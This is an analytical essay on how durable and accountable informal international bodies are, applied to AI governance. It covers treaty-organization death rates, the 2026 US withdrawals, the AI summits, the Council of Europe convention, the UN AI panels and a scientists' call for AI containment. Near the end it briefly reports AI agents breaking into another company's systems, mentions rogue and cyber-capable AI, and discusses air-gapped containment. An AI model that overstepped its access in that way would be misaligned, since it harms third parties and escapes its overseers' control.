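Gray's 2018 categories apply only to organizations that have had a secretariat. An informal body has no secretariat to keep running, so it can't become a zombie in quite the same way, but it could still meet every year and issue a communiqué that no government acts on. Nobody has counted how many informal bodies do this, which leaves a large gap in the evidence on their durability.

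### Comparing death rates

Treaty organizations end more often than scholars used to assume. In *Death of international organizations*, Eilstrup-Sangiovanni (2018) traced 561 organizations that states founded between 1815 and 2005. By 2015, 218 of them, or 39 percent, no longer existed. These had lasted 23 years on average, and about half had ended within two decades. Her breakdown covers 217 of the 218 cases.

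| How the organization ended | Number |
|---|---|
| A successor replaced it | 61 |
| Members dissolved it | 58 |
| It faded away through inactivity | 48 |
| It merged with another or was absorbed | 40 |
| Its founding treaty expired | 4 |
| Unknown | 6 |

Informal bodies appear much more likely to survive than treaty organizations. Of those on Vabulas and Snidal's list, 19 (13 percent) had ended without a replacement by 2017. Vabulas and Snidal compare this with 34 percent for treaty organizations, a figure based on the older Correlates of War list, and call informal bodies "remarkably durable".

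The two percentages count deaths differently. A treaty organization counts as dead if a successor replaces it or another organization absorbs it. An informal body that gives way to another informal body stays in Vabulas and Snidal's dataset under the newer name, and one that acquires a treaty or a secretariat counts as having formalized. Without successions and mergers, Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's figures include 116 dead treaty organizations, or 21 percent of the total. Debre and Dijkstra, who separate death from replacement and absorption, found that 36 of the 150 treaty organizations in their sample had died, or 24 percent. So the gap between the two kinds of body is closer to 10 points than 20.

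Age could explain the rest. The 94 bodies that were still purely informal in 2017 were 19 years old on average, and Vabulas and Snidal warn that they have had less time to die. Suppose, hypothetically, that an organization of either kind has a 1 percent chance of ending in any year. The share that has ended after n years is:

1 − 0.99ⁿ

If each body has a 1 percent chance of ending in any given year, about 17 percent will have ended after 19 years and 36 percent after 45 years. An older group can therefore have lost a much larger share of its bodies than a younger group with the same yearly risk.

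The rule for recording a death also makes informal bodies look longer-lived. Unless a history gives a clear end date, Vabulas and Snidal count a body as dead only after ten years without activity. A group that last met in 2010 would still have counted as alive in 2017. When they shortened the limit to five years, the death rate rose from 13 to 18 percent. Treaty organizations are less affected, because their members usually decide to dissolve, merge or replace them on a known date.

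However, informal bodies differ from treaty organizations in two other ways that should make them die more often. They are smaller, with 24 members on average against 37, and 32 percent of them deal with security, against 4 percent of treaty organizations. In Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's data, organizations with large, varied memberships die less often than average, and security organizations die more often. But many treaty organizations closed during the two world wars and the end of European empires, while most informal bodies date from after 1980.

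The evidence counts against the expectation that informal bodies collapse quickly, but it doesn't show that they last longer than treaty organizations. Informal bodies that acquired both a treaty and a secretariat took more than 20 years on average to do so. Vabulas and Snidal know of no case in which a treaty organization became informal.

### Staff protect better than clauses

Debre and Dijkstra tested which features of treaty organizations help them survive. Only the size of the secretariat had a significant effect. Organizations with more than 50 permanent staff were less likely to die. Flexible treaty terms, such as clauses on withdrawal and amendment, had no significant effect, and neither did wars between members or declining economies.

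The result for staff size is less certain than it sounds. Debre and Dijkstra had exact staff numbers for only 100 of the 150 organizations, and most of the other 50 had failed. They classified each organization as large or small by its last available figure, though older yearbooks suggest that few ever changed category. Governments may also give large staffs to organizations they already intend to keep, in which case a large staff would be more a sign of durability than a cause of it.

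Informal bodies don't seem to be the most fragile organizations, as we would expect if staff are what protects an organization. A treaty organization with ten employees may be the most vulnerable, because it costs enough to attract a finance ministry's attention but has too few people to defend it. A group with no staff has no one to defend it either, but closing it saves no money.

### The American withdrawals of January 2026

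On 7 January 2026, Donald Trump ordered US agencies to withdraw from 66 bodies "as soon as possible". The order, published in the Federal Register as *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026), lists 35 bodies outside the United Nations and 31 within it. It followed a review of every international organization the United States belonged to and every treaty it was party to, so it is an unusual test of whether formality protects a body.

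Jean Galbraith explains in *Retreating from Internationalism* (Verfassungsblog, 2026) that most of the 66 are not organizations or treaties, despite the order's title. The UN half is mainly departments, offices and funds with no separate membership to give up. The other half includes many informal groups.

The founding documents of the 35 non-UN bodies allow a rough comparison. At least ten bodies have their own treaty, including the International Renewable Energy Agency, the International Tropical Timber Organization and the Inter-American Institute for Global Change Research. At least four are groups of governments without a treaty: the Freedom Online Coalition, the Global Counterterrorism Forum, the Global Forum on Migration and Development, and the Partnership for Atlantic Cooperation. Many of the rest are hard to classify or are not bodies of states, such as a forum of highway research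 laboratories.

The United States may belong to more treaty bodies than informal ones, so these counts don't mean that treaty bodies were at greater risk. Vabulas and Snidal found that each G8 country belonged to between 47 and 59 informal bodies. If all four groups meet their definition, the United States left roughly 7 to 9 percent of its informal bodies. Calculating the same percentage for treaty bodies would require sorting all US memberships by the same rules.

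Subject matter is a better guide than legal form to which bodies the administration chose to leave. Many of them work on climate and the environment, and others on gender, development or democracy. The administration kept the United States in both the G7, which has no treaty, and the OECD, which has one. The withdrawal order mentions no body devoted to AI. It does include the Global Counterterrorism Forum, which the United States helped to found.

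Formality mainly affected how the United States could leave. It could leave some bodies at once, but it has to give a year's notice to leave the climate convention. Within the United Nations, it can stop attending meetings and making voluntary contributions, but it still owes regular dues under the UN Charter. Galbraith doubts that it will always pay them. Opinio Juris criticizes the order for treating withdrawing from a treaty and ending support for a voluntary programme as the same kind of act.

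Legal form also affects how a state can rejoin a body it has left. A later US president could return to an informal group by sending a delegation. The United States would have to rejoin the climate convention before it could rejoin the Paris Agreement on climate change. Galbraith argues that a president could rejoin the convention by relying on the Senate's 1992 consent, but no president has tried this.

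A low price protects a body from governments that want to save money, but the order suggests that a government may still leave to make a political point. Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Selective Exit From Global Groups Is Tamer Than Feared* (2026) reports an estimate that spending on the 66 bodies was less than 3 percent of what the United States had contributed to international organizations in 2023. Leaving them saved little money, but it also had few drawbacks and let the administration announce a large number of withdrawals.

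A body can outlive the departure of a member. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas find in *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?* that some withdrawals speed up an organization's death, while the exit of a region's dominant state can prompt reform or bring countries back. Some organizations stop working without formally closing. The international commissions for the Elbe, Oder and Danube rivers all had treaties. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni writes that they never met again after Germany left in November 1936, although their members never dissolved them.

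### Four AI summits without an organization

The AI summits that governments have held since 2023 have no treaty, permanent staff or fixed membership. Each host chooses whom to invite and what to discuss. The summits are therefore a conference series rather than an informal organization under Vabulas and Snidal's criteria.

| Summit | Official name | Main results |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | AI Safety Summit | A declaration by 28 countries and the EU, and a plan for a scientific report on AI risks |
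| Seoul, May 2024 | AI Seoul Summit | Safety commitments by 16 companies, and the statement that led to the safety institute network |
| Paris, February 2025 | AI Action Summit | A statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, which the United States and Britain did not sign |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | AI Impact Summit | A declaration endorsed by more than 80 countries and organizations, including the United States |

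The series held four summits in 27 months, and Switzerland plans to host the next one in Geneva in 2027. Some countries helped run more than one summit, which gave the series some continuity. Britain co-hosted the Seoul summit with South Korea, and India co-chaired the Paris summit a year before hosting its own.

The purpose of the AI summits has changed more than their schedule. At Bletchley, governments warned that general-purpose AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" in areas such as cybersecurity and biotechnology (quoted in Natorski). They also mentioned AI's benefits, but they had met to discuss safety. France gave more attention to investment and AI in the public interest, and India to development and wider access. By New Delhi, the event had become much larger and included a trade exhibition.

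This flexibility probably helped the series survive. France and India had their own reasons to host a summit, and might have had less interest in one whose agenda Britain had fixed in 2023. The broader subject also made it easier for the United States to sign in New Delhi after refusing in Paris. But it left governments worried about dangerous AI without a summit devoted to that danger.

Safety work continued mainly where somebody had a standing task and the staff to do it. The report planned at Bletchley became the *International AI Safety Report*, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. An interim version appeared before the Seoul summit, the full report before Paris and a second edition before New Delhi. Its secretariat is at Britain's AI Security Institute, so one government could put the report at risk by withdrawing its support. The safety institute network also survived, although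 it has dropped "safety" from its name. But no permanent official has the job of checking at each summit whether companies kept the promises they made in Seoul.

### The Council of Europe's convention

The main treaty on AI shows how slow treaty-making can be. The Council of Europe, a human rights organization with 46 member states, began negotiating its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence in April 2022, after more than two years of preparatory work. The European Union and 11 non-member countries, including the United States and Japan, also took part. Negotiators finished the text in March 2024, and the convention opened for signature in Vilnius that September, 29 months after the talks began.

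Ten parties signed on the first day, including the United States, Britain, Israel and the European Union. Canada and Japan followed in February 2025. To bring the treaty into force, five signatories must ratify it, including at least three members of the Council of Europe. It then takes effect on the first day of the month after a further three months have passed. In September 2025, a year after the first signatures, no signatory had ratified it.

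If five signatories had ratified the convention that day, it would have entered into force on 1 January 2026, 45 months after negotiations began. The earlier hypothetical comparison assumed 36 months for a treaty and 6 for an informal deal. With 45 months and the same assumptions about compliance:

0.4 × (H − 6) = 0.8 × (H − 45)

H = 84

The treaty would overtake the informal deal only if the terms stayed useful for at least seven years, instead of five and a half.

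The assumption that states keep twice as many promises under the treaty may also be too generous here. Parties must ensure that AI used by public authorities respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but each can choose how to address risks from private companies. The convention also leaves out national defence and largely exempts national security. A binding text can therefore set less demanding standards for AI developers than a voluntary code, whose 11 actions are addressed to them.

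The convention's advantage is that, once it is in force, parties will have to report on how they apply it and meet regularly as a conference, with support from the Council of Europe's existing staff. No single presidency can drop the subject, as can happen in the G7. A party may still leave with about three months' notice, a weaker barrier than the climate convention's. The convention was not on Trump's January 2026 list, but the review behind the list covered treaties to which the United States was a party, and the United States had only signed this one.

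### Two UN bodies created by resolution

The United Nations chose an option between a treaty and an informal group. In the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, governments agreed to set up a scientific panel and a regular dialogue on AI. The General Assembly created both in August 2025 by a resolution, which no parliament had to ratify. Every UN member can take part in the dialogue.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General proposes them after an open call, and the Assembly appoints them. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer. They summarize existing research in an annual report meant to inform policy without recommending any. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings together governments and others to discuss such findings. The resolution scheduled its first meeting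 for July 2026 in Geneva and its second for 2027 in New York, alongside existing UN events. Each meeting ends with a summary by the co-chairs, so no government has to accept a negotiated text. Both bodies cover only non-military uses of AI.

Neither body is informal by Vabulas and Snidal's rules, because both operate inside a treaty organization. They have access to UN staff and premises from the start, whereas GPAI had to arrange these by contract. But the resolution asks the Secretary-General to support them largely from existing resources, while the United States is far behind on its UN dues. The Assembly could also change or end either body with another resolution.

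The most obvious model for the UN's AI panel is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which UN bodies also created without a treaty. The climate panel has operated since 1988, and it is on Trump's list of organizations for the United States to leave. A government cannot withdraw from the AI panel, because the panel's experts do not represent their countries. It can oppose their appointment, as the United States did in February 2026, but the General Assembly decides by majority and appointed them anyway. In the G7, where decisions need consensus, American opposition was enough to stop the high-level group on AI safety.

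### China's proposed organization

Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025, with the city as its provisional headquarters. Xi Jinping repeated the proposal at the Asia-Pacific summit in South Korea that November. At that point it was still a proposal, with no members and no agreed founding text. Natorski cites a 2023 survey in which Maas and Villalobos had already found 47 suggestions for international AI institutions.

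China's plan stands out because a leading AI power is offering a site and political backing. The name and headquarters suggest a formal organization, but they don't settle its legal status. China could found it with a treaty, which would take time and require other governments to ratify it, or with a declaration that they could sign in a day. The size of its staff may matter more to its survival. Debre and Dijkstra's evidence suggests that a treaty would give the organization little protection if it had only a dozen officials in Shanghai.

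## Who can hold an informal body to account

An organization can last for decades without having to explain itself to the people its decisions affect, whether or not it is based on a treaty. But governments that work informally avoid several occasions on which they would otherwise have to publish a text or defend it.

*The Exercise of Public Authority through Informal International Lawmaking* (Pauwelyn, Wessel and Wouters, 2011) starts from the political scientist Mark Bovens's definition of accountability as a relationship in which someone has to explain and justify their conduct to others. Those others can ask questions and pass judgement, and the person explaining may face consequences. The definition raises the questions of who must explain a decision, to whom, and what can happen to those who explain it poorly.

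Pauwelyn and his co-authors use the term "informal international lawmaking" for cases where public officials set standards across borders but skip some of the usual formalities. The officials might write a guideline instead of a treaty, meet outside any international organization, or be regulators instead of diplomats. The term covers the work of both informal bodies and transgovernmental networks.

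The answers to the three questions depend on who is asking.

| Who asks | Who has to answer | What the asker can do |
|---|---|---|
| A national legislature | Its own ministers | Withhold money or, in a parliamentary system, remove the government |
| A national court | The agency that applies the text at home | Strike down the national measure, but not the international text |
| A state outside the group | Nobody | Refuse to endorse or follow the text |
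| The public | Its own elected leaders | Criticize them or vote them out |

Ministers in an informal body each answer for its decisions in their own country, and nobody can question the group as a whole. If the group decides by consensus and keeps no public minutes, a minister can tell parliament that a weak text was the most the others would accept, and parliament has no way to check that claim.

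Pauwelyn and colleagues think the most serious gap at the international level is probably accountability to countries and people who are affected by an informal group but not part of it. A Canadian official in the safety institute network has a superior who approved the trip and expects results, but a hospital in Peru that relies on the network's testing methods has no one to complain to.

### What disappears along with the treaty

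Many governments have to show their parliament a treaty before it takes effect, and legislators can hold hearings and sometimes reject it. But legislators often hear about a non-binding text only after ministers have adopted it. They can still ask questions afterward. French senators learned this way why the G7's high-level group on AI safety had stalled, two weeks after the meeting.

Informal texts are also less certain to be published. UN members have to register their treaties with the United Nations, which publishes them. Pauwelyn and colleagues reported in 2011 that Britain did not usually publish its non-binding memoranda of understanding. German ministries had instructions to ask whether an understanding "below the threshold of an international agreement" would do instead. Choosing an informal text can therefore be ordinary administrative practice rather than an attempt to hide something.

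The main AI texts are public, including the Hiroshima code and GPAI's terms of reference. Outsiders are less likely to have the drafts, the minutes or any record of who objected to what.

Judges can do little about a text that creates no legal duty, and an informal body may not be a legal person that anyone can sue. *The International Legal Form and Status of Informal International Lawmaking Bodies*, a chapter on networks of regulators and similar bodies, argues that clarity about legal status matters for accountability. Suppose a regulator banned an AI model because it did badly in a joint test by several safety institutes. The developer could challenge the ban in a national court, which might examine the test, but the developer probably could not sue the network that designed the test. Pauwelyn and colleagues argue that people need access to some court or administrative remedy wherever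 an informal network directly affects their rights, for example by listing them as terrorists.

Records are also harder to find. If a group has no secretariat bound by record-keeping rules, its papers may be scattered among its members, each with its own law on access to information. A researcher who wanted the full history of a G7 decision might have to file requests with seven governments.

### The American reporting duty

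The United States has partly closed this gap for its own commitments. Since September 2023, the State Department has had to send Congress the text of significant non-binding instruments every month. It must also explain the legal authority for each one and publish most of them within 120 days after they take effect. According to the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026), these rules cover an instrument if it could reasonably be expected to have a significant impact on US foreign policy, or if a senior member of one of the two foreign affairs committees has asked about it in writing.

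Either the chair of each committee or its most senior minority-party member can make such a request. In April 2025 the senior minority member of the Senate committee asked for the arrangements under which El Salvador was detaining people removed from the United States. The State Department included the diplomatic notes in its report for May. A chair or senior minority member could likewise request any written terms of the US-China channel for AI incidents.

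The law has a large gap because it exempts instruments made under the authority of the Defense Department, the armed forces or the intelligence agencies. According to the Cato Institute (2026), the Defense Department identified more than 6,000 non-binding agreements in response to a lawsuit by Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway. The exemption does not cover every instrument on military matters. For example, the State Department has reported a multilateral understanding on the responsible military use of AI.

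The other gap concerns spoken promises. Officials must write down the substance of a binding oral agreement, but the Congressional Research Service finds no explicit requirement to do so for a non-binding one. If Trump and Xi only talked at Shenzhen about keeping humans involved in military decisions, Congress may never receive a text.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published the first audit of the new reporting duty, *International Commitments*, in 2026. It covers the 311 binding agreements and non-binding instruments that the State Department reported between October 2023 and March 2025. The department reported 90 of them late, by an average of 2.3 monthly cycles.

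| | Binding agreements | Non-binding instruments |
|---|---|---|
| Reported late to Congress | 30 percent | 25 percent |
| Published by July 2025 (estimate) | 77 percent | 100 percent |
| Published within 120 days (estimate) | 38 percent | 78 percent |

The department did better with non-binding instruments on all three measures. But these figures cover only what agencies chose to submit. The auditors did not search for instruments that agencies had failed to report, so nobody knows how complete the record is. Each month the department asks agencies to submit anything that qualifies, but it doesn't ask them to confirm that they have nothing more to report. GAO recommended that it periodically ask for this confirmation, and the department rejected the idea as unreasonable.

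The legal explanations also lack detail. The State Department attached the same paragraph about the president's constitutional powers to the non-binding instruments it reported, although the law requires a detailed description of the authority for each. A reader who doesn't know when the department published an instrument may have to look through dozens of monthly files, because the website has no way to search them all at once.

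The law makes clear who must explain and to whom, but it adds few consequences. Congress doesn't vote on a non-binding instrument and usually sees it after officials have concluded it. Congress can still cut funding or pass a law in response, but only if it knows the commitment exists. Publication on an American website also helps people abroad, whose own government may not have released the text.

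### States without a seat

Most governments had no part in writing the main AI texts. In 2024 the UN's High-Level Advisory Body on AI examined seven international AI initiatives outside the United Nations, including the OECD's principles and the Bletchley declaration. It found that 118 of the UN's 193 member states had joined none of them, and only the seven members of the G7 had joined them all.

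Membership has widened since then. The Hiroshima Friends Group had 69 countries by August 2026 and GPAI had 46. If no country belonged to both, the number of UN members outside both would be:

193 − 69 − 46 = 78

The figure would be 124 if every GPAI country were also in the Friends Group. The true figure is probably closer to 124, because rich countries tend to join both.

This expansion is the main reply to the complaint about exclusion. Seven governments can agree on a text in months, and others can choose to endorse it later. A government with few AI specialists may prefer a ready-made code to years of negotiations it can't afford to staff.

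Endorsing a text brings little influence over it. The first members of the Friends Group joined seven months after the G7 had settled the code's 11 actions, and the Center for AI and Digital Policy's timeline, *Hiroshima AI Process*, still lists 11. The group has its own action plan, so its members have some say in how to promote the code.

Companies may have had more influence than these governments over how reporting works. From July to September 2024, 20 organizations from 10 countries tested the OECD's questionnaire, and G7 ministers reviewed the results before reporting opened. The center, a civil society group that has joined the partners' side of the process, has had less success. In June 2025 it urged the G7 to turn the principles into enforceable rules, but that December ministers still described company reporting as voluntary. This is weak evidence about influence, since the G7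 might have turned down the same request from anyone.

Governments gain more from a seat when it comes with a vote or control of the agenda. The six GPAI members outside the OECD can block a decision in the merged partnership, and India could change the subject of the AI summit when it hosted one. An endorser can sanction the G7 only by withdrawing its endorsement, which does little harm unless many others do the same.

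Countries outside the G7 also write AI texts. *Pragmatic pluralism* (Turobov, Coyle and Harding, 2025) draws on 327 AI documents from four groups, including 99 from the African Union and 85 from the Association of Southeast Asian Nations. It argues that different regions can pursue similar aims by different means and don't need one common set of rules. This is persuasive for matters a government can handle at home, such as training workers or reducing bias in public services. It helps much less with a dangerous model built in California, because neither regional group has authority over the developer.

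Giving every state a seat doesn't solve that problem either. The UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on trustworthy AI by consensus in March 2024, but *The UN General Assembly Adopts US-Led Resolution* notes that the resolution created neither rules nor a process for drafting a binding agreement.

### The scientists' letter

In October 2026, about 400 scientists, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for an international body on AI containment. They argued in an open letter that voluntary commitments by companies are not enough. In September, six AI companies had signed a White House accord on safety measures that had no formal means of enforcement. According to Channel NewsAsia's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026), the scientists also wanted developers to keep their most advanced models "air-gapped" at first, or cut off from outside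 networks, and under independent oversight. The proposed body's standards would apply to the whole industry, and it would eventually publish its register of security incidents.

The scientists asked developers to adopt strict containment voluntarily and immediately, while governments work on a formal system. An informal body could write the standards and keep the register. But it would need legal powers to enter a laboratory or fine a company, or governments willing to use their powers on its behalf.

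One argument for relying on voluntary coordination is that companies already have reasons to prevent these incidents. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign the letter and has blamed recent incidents mainly on engineering failures. The signatories partly agree, and *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI* quotes them describing some incidents as "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices".

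OpenAI's agents compromised another company's systems when they broke into Hugging Face. Better engineering would prevent such lapses, but a developer that bears only part of the damage will tend to spend too little on preventing it. This is a reason for outside enforcement even if the technical fix is simple.

The case for voluntary action is stronger where every participant gains. In an open letter from August 2026, OpenAI and other companies called for a collective response to AI-enabled cyberattacks and pointed out that one organization's verified fixes can protect many others. DW lists Cisco, SAP and Deutsche Telekom among the signatories. Companies are likely to share fixes much more readily than they report incidents, because they lose little by sharing a fix but may lose customers or face a lawsuit if they report their own failure.

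A register that depends on voluntary reports could also mislead its readers. Suppose that 90 minor and 10 serious incidents happen in a year, and that companies report 60 percent of the minor ones and 20 percent of the serious ones. The register would show 54 minor incidents and 2 serious ones, so serious incidents would seem to make up less than 4 percent of the total instead of 10 percent. If companies reported 40 percent of serious incidents the following year, the register would show twice as many serious incidents even if the same number had happened.

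Another argument for voluntary coordination is that it is politically feasible. In September 2025 more than 200 prominent people, including 10 Nobel laureates, called for binding "red lines" on AI, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. According to Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI*, the statement was unlikely to lead to concrete rules, largely because of American opposition. An international body without the United States could not inspect most leading developers, but some of them already publish reports under the Hiroshima code.

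National law is a third possibility. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told Reuters a few days before the letter that the EU's AI Act was enough to deal with rogue AI systems. A country without such a law would have to rely on laws passed elsewhere.

Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, propose much stronger powers than the scientists do. Under their treaty, any developer that trained a model with more than a set amount of computing power would face audits of the model, its security and the company's management. A network of safety institutes could stop development if the risks were unacceptable. But the paper acknowledges that testing is an immature science and can't certify a model as safe, so the institutes would sometimes have to halt a project on uncertain evidence. Containment is easier to enforce, because an inspector can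 check whether a computer is connected to an outside network without first determining how dangerous the model is.

### Are formal bodies any better?

A treaty does not guarantee accountability. Stone's work on the International Monetary Fund describes opaque decisions and a leading state that can take control when its interests are at stake. Pauwelyn and colleagues note that people can't normally hold formal organizations legally accountable after the fact. In *The stagnation of international law*, Pauwelyn, Wessel and Wouters (2012) reject the assumption that traditional international law is legitimate by definition and informal lawmaking is not.

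Informal lawmaking can be more open than treaty-making. Parliaments usually approve a treaty once and as a whole, while regulators can keep revising a guideline as they learn how it works. The US Food and Drug Administration invites public comments on drug standards written by an informal network of regulators and companies, just as it does for its own rules. A patient group may have a better chance of influencing those standards than of influencing a treaty that diplomats negotiate in private.

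The Hiroshima reports provide a more modest form of accountability, in that anyone can read them and challenge a claim. A treaty body that collected the same information in confidence might know more and be able to act on it, but outsiders would have less to check.

Openness depends on more than legal form, but a treaty can make it an entitlement. If a treaty requires a body to publish its decisions or hear from every member, the body can't simply stop when that becomes inconvenient. The openness of an informal body usually depends on whoever is running it. Pauwelyn and colleagues warn that powerful states may escape informal rules when under pressure, while weaker ones can be as constrained in practice as they would be by a treaty.

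### Remedies that need no treaty

Members of an informal body could publish minutes. Pauwelyn and colleagues propose that such groups explain what they decided, which options they rejected and which subjects they left off the agenda. That would help parliaments most, because they could check a minister's claim that other governments were to blame for a decision. Members could hold back sensitive passages, such as details of a security weakness, and release them later. If they had to publish everything immediately, they might settle the difficult questions off the record instead.

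Informal bodies could set dates for reviewing their work. When officials proposed merging GPAI with the OECD's AI programme, their concept note contained no assessment of what the working groups had achieved. With a review every three years, members would have to say whether a project had worked before continuing it. An outside reviewer would be more credible than members judging their own work.

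Outside auditors could check a sample of company reports. If they chose 6 of the 31 Hiroshima reports at random each year, a company would have a 19 percent chance of an audit in any one year. Over three years its chance of at least one audit would be:

1 − (25/31)³ = 0.48

Companies would have to agree to show the auditors their records. The OECD could mark each report as audited, not audited or audit refused, which would give companies some reason to cooperate without a legal penalty. But this might also lead companies that now report voluntarily to stop, and those with the most to hide would probably stop first.

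Finally, members could give outsiders a seat, or at least let them comment on a draft before members adopt it. The G7 could reserve places in its AI talks for a few Friends Group members, chosen by that group, and publish replies to their proposals. GPAI once went further and gave independent experts half the votes on its Steering Committee. Its members took those votes away in the merger, which shows that outsiders can easily lose a role that no treaty protects.

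An organization can get into trouble when it tries to satisfy too many overseers with different standards, a problem the political scientist Jonathan Koppell called "multiple accountabilities disorder." An informal body without staff would be especially vulnerable, because the same officials would have to do the work and answer every question about it.

The governments that would have to adopt these remedies often benefit from the lack of scrutiny. A national legislature can act without their agreement, as Congress did when it imposed the reporting duty. The British Parliament, for example, could require ministers to publish their aims before each G7 meeting on AI and to state afterwards which proposals they had supported. The other governments might then speak more carefully in front of the British delegation.
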